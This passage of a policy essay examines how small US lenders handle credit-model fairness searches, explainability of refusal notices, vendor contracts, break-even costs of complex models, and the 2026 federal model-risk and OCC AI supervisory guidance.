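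The main reply is that the finished model does not use race. Two people with the same file get the same score, and nobody loses a loan they were entitled to under the old model, since applicants have no right to a particular model. Black and colleagues reject the industry's view that developers may not use protected information at all. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam after white candidates did better. But it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A lender that searches for a less biased model before using one is closer to an employer designing a test than to a city throwing out its results.

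The new comments to Regulation B on intentional proxies weaken this reply because they also cover an intention to advantage a group. An applicant who lost out could argue that the comments cover a model chosen because it approves more Black applicants. The lender could answer that it removed an unnecessary barrier and that the new model predicts default just as well.

The legal risk of reducing bias depends on the method. Comparing finished models is the easiest to defend, and some legal departments have approved it. Reweighting, adversarial training and fairness penalties are riskier because they use race during training. Using a different cut-off for each racial group, or changing borderline decisions according to race, is disparate treatment of the individual applicant. For mortgages, and in states such as Illinois that still have an effects test, a lender also takes a risk by not searching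 for a less discriminatory model.

### How much accuracy "about as well" allows

US law has never settled how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) collects several legal wordings, including "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and "serve the same purpose". Legal authorities also differ on who bears the burden of proof. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the credit union regulator wrote in 1995 that the lender would have to show that no less discriminatory alternative was available, whereas the usual three-step test requires the challenger to show that one was.

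Lenders have filled the gap with their own limits. Some allow a 1% or 2% loss in performance, while others accept none. One vendor had heard developers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Another participant pointed out that the same firms let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates that much deterioration can hardly object to an equal loss from making the model fairer.

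Lenders can fairly reply that they tolerate deterioration because retraining is expensive, whereas choosing a worse model gives up profit for no business reason. That justifies counting the lost profit, but not a tolerance of zero. Zero is meaningless for a small lender anyway, because its own data can't distinguish two models that differ by one AUC point. A lender would do better to decide before the search how much expected profit it will give up. Otherwise the people who want to keep the old model can set the tolerance after seeing the results.

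### Whether a repaired model is harder to explain

A lender that uses the repaired model must still give the true reasons for each refusal. Dropping a factor makes this easier, and a scorecard trained on reweighted data can be explained like any other scorecard. An adversary or a penalty is used only in training, so the lender can compute the reasons as it would for any other model of the same type.

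However, the weights may stop making sense. If members of group B tend to have short credit histories, a penalty on the gap between the groups could lead the training program to reward short histories, even though long ones are safer. An applicant with a 20-year record might then receive a notice giving "length of credit history" as a reason for refusal. The reason would be accurate but confusing, and the lender would have to explain to an examiner why the model penalises a sign of reliability.

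The lender can prevent this by requiring each factor to keep its expected direction during the repair, with the same constraints it would use on boosted trees. That rules out some candidate models and may leave a larger disparity. Fairness and explanation therefore conflict in some repairs, but a lender can avoid most of the conflict by searching only among models it would be willing to explain.

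## The small lender's choice between simple, complex and bought models

Explaining a complex model and testing it for bias take about as much work for a lender that makes 500 loans a year as for one that makes 500,000. People who say that small lenders must choose between accuracy and explainability usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Complex models predict default better than simple ones.
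2. A lender can explain a complex model's refusals well enough to satisfy the law only with extra checking.
3. The checking has a fixed cost, which a large lender can spread over many loans and a small one cannot.
4. A small lender must therefore accept either worse predictions or legal risk.

Some people claim that nobody can explain a complex model well enough. If they are right, the problem is no worse for small lenders than for large ones, because a bank with a hundred data scientists faces the same choice as a credit union with none. Small lenders have a special problem only if explanation is possible but expensive.

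### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Complex models predict better than plain logistic regression on large credit datasets, but boosted trees lost nearly all of that lead when researchers trained them on only 750 loans. Additive models, which use one curve per factor, roughly matched boosted trees in broader tests. A small lender that trains a model on its own loans therefore often loses little accuracy by keeping it readable. It may lose more if the alternative is a model trained on other people's data, such as a vendor's model or a tabular foundation model.

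The claim about explanation is partly true. The better tools find factors that clearly affect a complex model's refusals, but nobody can prove that the four factors on a notice were the four most important. FinRegLab (2026), the research centre that tested commercial explanation tools, advises lenders to check that an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. A small lender can do this by running the neighbour and perturbation tests on its own refusals, if it has someone who knows how.

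A complex model also has a fixed cost, but it is smaller than it looks, because a lender with a scorecard also has to write notices, keep records and check for disparities. Only the extra work that complexity adds should count against the complex model.

The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because a lender can buy a model instead of building one, and a model it builds can be neither crude nor opaque. A simple model can also carry legal risk. The online student lender Earnest used a scorecard that people could read, but still paid $2.5 million to settle claims, including that it penalized applicants for the colleges they attended and explained its decisions with false reasons picked from a drop-down menu.

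### A break-even example

Whether the extra accuracy is worth paying for depends mostly on how many loans a lender makes. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a complex model cuts the default rate among approved loans from 5.0% to 4.6%, each default costs $5,600, and the model adds $150,000 a year in staff, software and outside testing. The number of loans at which the model pays for itself is

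N = yearly extra cost / (fall in default rate × cost of a default) = 150,000 / (0.004 × 5,600) ≈ 6,700

Each loan saves the lender $22.40 on average, so it needs about 6,700 loans a year to cover the cost. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row:

| Assumption | Saving per loan | Loans needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $22.40 | 6,700 |
| A default costs $2,000 | $8.00 | 18,750 |
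| A default costs $9,000 | $36.00 | 4,200 |
| Defaults fall only to 4.84% | $8.96 | 16,700 |
| Extra costs are $30,000 | $22.40 | 1,340 |
| Extra costs are $30,000, plus a fee of $10 per loan | $12.40 | 2,400 |

The credit union with 5,100 loans on its books makes about 1,300 loans a year if each lasts four years on average. The better model would save it $22.40 a loan, or about $29,000 a year, which would not cover $150,000 in added costs. If a vendor did most of the work and the credit union's own costs fell to $30,000, it would almost break even before paying the vendor.

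The assumed fall in defaults is generous. If 8% of applicants would default and the lender approves the best 80%, cutting defaults from 5.0% to 4.6% takes an improvement of about 2.5 AUC points. Boosted trees could plausibly gain that much over a plain logistic regression when there is plenty of data. A gain of one AUC point would cut defaults to roughly the 4.84% in the table. Compared with a good additive model, the complex model's gain might be close to zero, and then no number of loans would justify the expense. A lender should therefore compare a complex model with the best readable one available, rather than with its old scorecard.

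The $150,000 is a guess. For comparison, Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for 0.4 of an employee to handle its new law on automated decisions, which comes to about $115,000 for a full-time post. At that rate, $150,000 pays for one specialist and a modest amount of software and outside testing. The added cost would be lower for a lender that already employs a data scientist, and might be higher for one that had to commission an independent validation every year.

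A small legal risk raises the break-even point only slightly. If the complex model added a 1% chance each year of a settlement as big as Earnest's $2.5 million, the expected cost would be $25,000 a year, and the break-even point would rise from 6,700 to 7,800 loans. But a settlement that size would take half the capital of a lender with $5 million, so such a lender would reasonably demand a bigger gain from the complex model than the expected cost implies.

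The lender would also struggle to tell whether the model worked. At 6,700 loans a year, the better model prevents about 27 defaults a year, but chance alone would make the difference between two years' totals vary by about 25. The lender might pay for several years before it could tell whether it was getting the promised improvement.

### What happens when competitors have better models

Competition, which the break-even calculation leaves out, gives small lenders a better reason to worry about accuracy. Suppose a scorecard gives a group of car-loan applicants a 7% risk of default, but half of them really have a 3% risk and the other half 11%. Using the earlier figures of $900 earned on a repaid loan and $8,100 lost on a default, the lender makes an average of $270 per loan, as long as both halves borrow from it.

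Now a rival starts using a model that can distinguish the two halves, and offers the safer applicants a lower rate. If all the safer applicants leave, the small lender keeps those with an 11% risk and loses $90 on each loan. Its unchanged scorecard is as accurate as before across all applicants, but the people who accept its offers are now riskier than their scores suggest.

According to RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, similarly warned that underinvesting in new technology may itself present material risks to a bank's long-term performance.

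A small lender loses its safer borrowers faster the more they shop around. Many credit union members go there first because it holds their current account, and it may know things about them that a national lender doesn't. A young online lender that gets its customers from a price comparison site has much less protection. It should watch whether applicants who accept its offers default more often than their scores predict, which is an early sign that a competitor is taking the safer ones.

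### Four options compared

A small lender can combine the options in this table, but they have different strengths:

| Option | Predicting default | Giving reasons | Testing for bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own scorecard | Hard to beat with few past loans, weaker with many | Read from the points | Staff can review every factor, but have few applicants to test | Low |
| Own interpretable machine-learning model | Close to boosted trees on summarised credit data, given enough past defaults | Read from the curves | As for a scorecard, with more settings to adjust | Part of a specialist's time |
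| Vendor model | Possibly the best, if the vendor's data resemble the lender's applicants | Depends on what the vendor supplies | The vendor has enough applicants; the lender has to obtain the results | A fee per application, plus checking |
| General language model as assistant | Not designed to estimate default | Sound only if a person or another model makes the decision | Needs pairs of test files, repeated after each update | A small fee, plus staff time to check its work |

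The scorecard's main weakness is that 43 delinquent loans are too few to set the weights for 12 factors reliably. The lender can instead use a bought credit score as one factor and add three or four of its own, such as income and time in the job. This uses the bureau's data while keeping most of the model readable. If the bought score is the main reason for a refusal, the lender probably has to name the key factors behind it, because an applicant learns very little from "credit score" alone.

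An additive model makes sense for a lender with several hundred past defaults and someone who can check the model's curves. Free software will fit one in minutes, but it takes longer to decide whether a strange bend in a curve reflects a real pattern or just a few unlucky borrowers. For a lender that makes 3,000 loans a year, this seems the best choice, since it gets much of the accuracy of a complex model and avoids most of the work of explaining one.

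A vendor's model can draw on data from hundreds of thousands of loans, but a small lender still has to check whether it suits local borrowers. The lender has too few defaults to compare AUCs usefully, so comparing the predicted number of defaults with the actual number is more practical. If the vendor's model predicts a 4% default rate on 1,000 approved loans, the lender should expect 40 defaults, and the total would normally fall between 28 and 52 if the model is accurate. If 60 people default, something is wrong with the model, the data the lender feeds it, or the local economy.

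The general language model is more useful for pulling figures from pay slips and tax returns than for making predictions. Suppose it saves staff 15 minutes on each of 2,000 applications a year, and they spend five minutes checking each result. The lender gains about 330 hours a year, even if its predictions don't improve. It still has to test the extraction. If it finds no errors in 200 files, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 30 of the 2,000 applications. If one of those errors leads to a refusal for low income, the reason in the notice will be false even though the scorecard worked correctly.

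### Who answers for a vendor's reasons

When a lender uses a bought model to refuse an applicant, ECOA makes the lender, as the creditor, responsible for giving accurate reasons. A company that only sells scores usually isn't a creditor. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports the bureau's position that proprietary and machine-learning models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties. The bureau withdrew its earlier circulars on complex models, but the text of Regulation B leads to the same conclusion. A platform that also sets the loan's terms or helps decide who gets credit may be a creditor too, and then both companies are responsible.

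In a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asks Congress to make this responsibility explicit for AI. It wants applicants to be able to hold the lender liable, and the lender to be able to recover from the vendor if the vendor caused the fault. Otherwise, it argues, each company can blame another while the applicant gets nothing. Existing law already lets applicants hold the lender liable for notices. Letting lenders recover from vendors would help small lenders more, because they can currently recover only what their contracts allow.

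Vendor contracts often let a lender recover very little. Suppose a vendor charges $8 per application and caps its liability at one year's fees. A lender with 500 applications a year could recover at most $4,000, whatever the mistake cost. Even without a cap, the lender can recover only what the vendor is able to pay, and the money can't undo a false notice.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can directly examine companies that provide services to banks. The NCUA, which supervises credit unions, has no such authority over technology vendors. It had that authority briefly, to deal with the year 2000 computer problem, but it expired at the end of 2001. Better Markets reported in August 2026 that the NCUA had been asking Congress for the authority for years, and that the Government Accountability Office and a council of federal financial regulators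 had repeatedly recommended granting it.

As a result, a community bank and a credit union could rent the same model from the same company, and only the bank's supervisor could inspect it. The credit union's examiner has to rely on whatever information the credit union got from the vendor. Giving the NCUA this authority would cost money, which credit unions would ultimately pay through the agency's fees. But one inspection of a vendor with 40 credit union clients would replace 40 sets of questions that the clients may be unable to answer.

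### What to ask for in a contract

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the three agencies, they still advise a bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. Combined with the notice rules, that suggests a fairly specific list of demands:

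- For every refusal, the vendor should supply the factors that counted most against the applicant, their contributions, and the reference group it compared the applicant with. It should also show which model factors stand behind each sentence in the notice.
- The lender should be able to run invented applicants through the model, so that it can change one factor at a time and see whether the stated reasons hold up.
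- The vendor should record the inputs and model version behind each score for at least 25 months, the period for which Regulation B makes lenders keep consumer applications, and hand the records over if the contract ends sooner.
- It should report default rates and bias tests for lenders with similar applicants, including the fairer alternatives it tried and why it rejected them. The results should be available at the lender's own cut-off.
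- It should give notice before it retrains the model or changes the factors, with enough time for the lender to repeat its checks.
- It should answer questions from the lender's examiners, and its liability for false reasons should be a good deal higher than a year's fees.

A credit union with 500 applications a year will not get all of this from a national vendor just by asking. It has a better chance if it buys with other credit unions, or if its core provider negotiates for all its clients. Colorado's new law will help by requiring developers to give lenders the information they need for their disclosures.

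A small lender can do without a vendor's source code, which few of its staff could read anyway, but it needs the reasons for individual refusals and the right to test them. Without these, it has no basis for sending a notice. If a vendor refuses both, the lender should buy something else, even if the vendor's AUC is two points higher.

### Model risk guidance since April 2026

Model risk management is the testing, documentation and oversight a bank applies to its models. From 2011, US banks followed detailed guidance on it, known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

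The new guidance describes checking whether a model's design and data make sense, comparing its predictions with what happened, and continuing to monitor it as borrowers and markets change. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing it with other models. People who are competent and independent enough to force a change should challenge the model. How much of this a bank does should depend on how much money is at stake and what the bank uses the model for.

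The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, three times the usual ceiling for a community bank. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have unusually many or complex models, or that do business outside traditional community banking. A $600 million bank with one scorecard is plainly outside the main audience, but a $2 billion bank that uses five boosted-tree models to make loans in 30 states for an online partner is probably within it.

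The guidance is also unenforceable. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance to national banks, also reiterates that community banks do not have to validate their models every year.

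The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. That withdrawal may matter more to applicants than the end of SR 11-7, because the new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a small bank's model predicted defaults well but gave 200 applicants a year the wrong reasons for a refusal, the bank could reasonably rate the model as low-risk under the guidance, even though each wrong explanation would violate ECOA.

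The agencies also left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Boosted trees and additive models are still covered, but for a language model that recommends refusing loans, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned, as did Better Markets in August, in its response to a separate request from the House Democrats. The agencies do not appear to have issued theirs since.

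Credit unions and most online lenders are outside this system, since the agencies that issued the guidance supervise banks. The guidance may still affect them, because a bank that buys an online lender's loans, or makes them in its own name, will want to see how the lender's model works.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap on generative AI by announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential, so the term includes tools such as a chatbot that summarises tax returns.

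The framework covers lending decisions, among other uses, and the OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems. Its 16 components fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A bank's controls could get stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a language model that recommends refusing loans needs closer control than one that helps write a staff newsletter.

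The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. When a bank refuses credit, the choice also affects the notice, because the reasons must come from the system unless an officer reviews each file.

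The OCC tells examiners to take account of a bank's size and complexity. According to Morrison Foerster, its framework neither adds requirements nor changes a bank's legal duties. The OCC acknowledges that a model's complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation. A small national bank can best use the framework to anticipate an examiner's questions about what the tool may do, who checks it, how the bank tested it, and what staff do when it fails.

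Most small banks have a state regulator instead. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Federal examiners had already started asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). So examiners may ask about a bank's language model even though the model risk guidance excludes it.

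### The case for lighter expectations

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has made the main official case for lighter rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she argues that supervisors had stretched the old model guidance beyond its original purpose. She says smaller banks have fewer resources than large ones but still need modern technology, so supervisory guidance should not keep them from adopting it. She said the agencies were also simplifying their guidance on working with outside companies, which she called vague in scope and application.

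Her argument is about access to credit as well as bankers' costs. In *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026), she suggests that AI and new kinds of data could help lenders serve people who have little credit history but enough cash flow to repay. If a small bank needs a year of documentation before it can try cash-flow data, it may keep refusing those people, and regulators will see no complaints about a model the bank never adopted.

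The Independent Community Bankers of America, the small banks' trade group, has urged senators to recognise the role of community banks in any new AI policy, according to Independent Banker's *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk*. At an event of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Fed's Bowman said that what works for large institutions with complex AI is not appropriate for smaller ones with simpler uses. Central Bank in Utah has only a handful of compliance staff and can't run a model validation department. If examiners expect one, the bank has to give up the technology or take staff from other compliance work.

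Calling the rules "guidance" did not always protect small banks from such expectations. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, notes that GAO found SR 11-7 to be legally a rule despite its label. The article agrees that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, so banks still face examiners' questions with less idea of what a good answer is. An unclear expectation can cost a small bank more than a strict one, because the bank has to pay a consultant to guess what examiners want.

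### The case for guaranteed explanations and audits

Better Markets argues that a lender should not use AI for a decision if the system cannot produce a specific and accurate reason for a refusal. The group wants lenders to show that a system can do this before they start using it, instead of leaving applicants to discover the problem afterwards. It would also require lenders to tell applicants when AI played a material part, search for less discriminatory alternatives, and submit to independent audits. NCLC (2026), the consumer law organisation, similarly asks for notice of AI use, specific reasons and a right to dispute the decision.

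The best argument for checking in advance is that applicants can't detect false reasons themselves. Someone told they were refused for "length of employment" can't tell that the real reason was card debt. The notice looks complete, so they don't complain or sue, and nobody finds out unless an examiner or auditor tests the model. According to Better Markets, a CFPB review from early 2025 found that institutions could not explain some of their credit models' refusals as the law requires.

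The group also objects to the exclusion of generative and agentic AI, arguing that the guidance now covers familiar statistical models but exempts the systems regulators understand least. State attorneys general have taken a similar position. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

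NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports Better Markets' complaint that the OCC's November framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

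Basil's complaints are only partly fair. The OCC does list governance by the board and senior management, but as something a bank "may" arrange. It says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, and elsewhere says the board may establish one. Those statements are consistent, but they could leave a small bank's directors unsure what to do.

### Which expectations should depend on size

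Better Markets and Bowman are closer on small lenders than their language suggests. Better Markets wants compliance duties adjusted so that fixed costs don't fall too heavily on small institutions, as long as applicants keep the same protection. It also supports shared AI infrastructure and fair vendor pricing for community banks. Bowman asks for a light touch on *lower-risk* uses and concedes that AI raises more substantial legal problems in credit decisions than in other uses.

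Her principle supports close attention to any model that refuses credit, whatever the size of the bank, because a false reason harms a small bank's applicant as much as a large bank's. It is reasonable to demand less paperwork from a small bank, since a ten-factor scorecard can be documented in a few pages, but its reasons for refusing credit should still have to be true, and ECOA does not vary that requirement by size.

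Better Markets, however, asks for more explanation than its examples justify. It cites Earnest as a case of discriminatory AI, but Earnest's model was a readable scorecard, so requiring explainable models would not have removed the college factor. A disparate impact test would have been more likely to lead to its removal. Independent testing is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, though it also costs more.

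Black and colleagues provide the best evidence that supervision affects what lenders do. They found that it had played a unique role in getting US lenders to test their models for discrimination, and that this role was almost completely missing from recent proposals on algorithmic bias. Many of the lenders they studied kept up their testing programmes because an examiner might ask about them. If examiners stop asking, as the OCC's have about disparate impact, lenders lose much of the reason to pay for testing. The study can't show how much testing small lenders would drop, but it suggests that voluntary good practice is a weak substitute for supervision.

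Audits are easier to afford if auditors test vendors instead of each lender. Suppose an audit costs $50,000. For a credit union with 500 applications a year, that is $100 per application, more than four times what the complex model saved on each loan in the break-even example. For a vendor that scores 20,000 applications a year for 40 such credit unions, it is $2.50. The credit unions would still have to check their own cut-offs, overrides and notices, but they could do most of that by reviewing a sample of files, without a data scientist.
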